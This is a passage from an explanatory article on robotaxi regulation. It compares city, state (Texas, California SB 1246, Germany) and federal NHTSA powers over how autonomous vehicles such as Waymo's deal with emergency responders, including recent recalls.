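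Austin has much less power because a 2017 Texas law bars cities from regulating the operation of automated vehicles. The council cannot cap Waymo's fleet or make its own rules about blocked ambulances. It can publish complaints, train its officers and hold hearings. Nobody from Waymo attended the hearing on the March shooting, though the company probably would have sent someone if the city controlled its permit.

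Cities argue that they should have more control because they deal with the consequences. Writing for the League of California Cities in support of SB 1246, Conklin said that existing California law did not require companies to help at the scene, which could leave local emergency staff to resolve the problem. Local officials also know which streets are too narrow for an engine to pass a stalled car and which station is the busiest at night.

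Companies reply that every additional set of rules makes it harder to operate. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association told legislators that SB 1246 had "no equivalence anywhere else in the United States" and would conflict with requirements about to take effect. A company that serves 15 cities would struggle if each demanded a different remote control system, and a robotaxi may cross several city boundaries in one trip.

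This is a good argument for common vehicle standards, but not for denying cities any say over particular streets. Human drivers already cope with local parking rules, school zones and temporary closures. Responders also have to deal with different controls and procedures for each company. State or national rules that made these uniform would help both responders and companies.

Germany's law on level 4 vehicles sets national technical requirements, but the authority responsible under state law must approve each area where the vehicles operate. This lets authorities judge local roads without requiring a separate vehicle design for every state. However, a company must apply again whenever it expands, which slows down even good services.

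### Federal action since July

NHTSA has the broadest reach, because a recall covers a company's vehicles in every state. In its letter of 8 July 2026, the agency told developers to focus their resources immediately on interactions with responders. It planned to meet with them by the end of the month to hear their solutions, and said it would use its enforcement powers against any that failed to address significant safety concerns.

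Four months later, Waymo filed the recall over how its cars respond to people who direct traffic by hand. Of the federal actions since the letter, this one bears most directly on responders. It covers a problem Austin's police had described since 2023, and it required a remedy for all 4,488 vehicles. The letter or the meetings may have prompted the recall, but the city's complaints and the company's own data could also have led to it. On the same day, Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, in addition to the one it had filed in June. NHTSA has also opened its inquiry into whether an earlier fix for school buses worked.

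A recall works well for faults that engineers can fix in software. It is less useful when a company has too few people to answer the phone, because the vehicle may be working as designed. States and cities are better placed to deal with staffing, phone lines and technicians, which are mostly what SB 1246 covers.

Federal law also generally bars states from setting vehicle safety standards that conflict with federal ones. The Assembly committee's staff warned that the draft's rules for the design of override systems might be invalid for that reason. The enacted law avoids some of this risk because it mostly describes what a company's staff must be able to do. If NHTSA adopts its own performance standards, states may have to give up some rules about the vehicle. They would have to give up fewer if their rules focused on how quickly a company answers, sends someone and clears the road.
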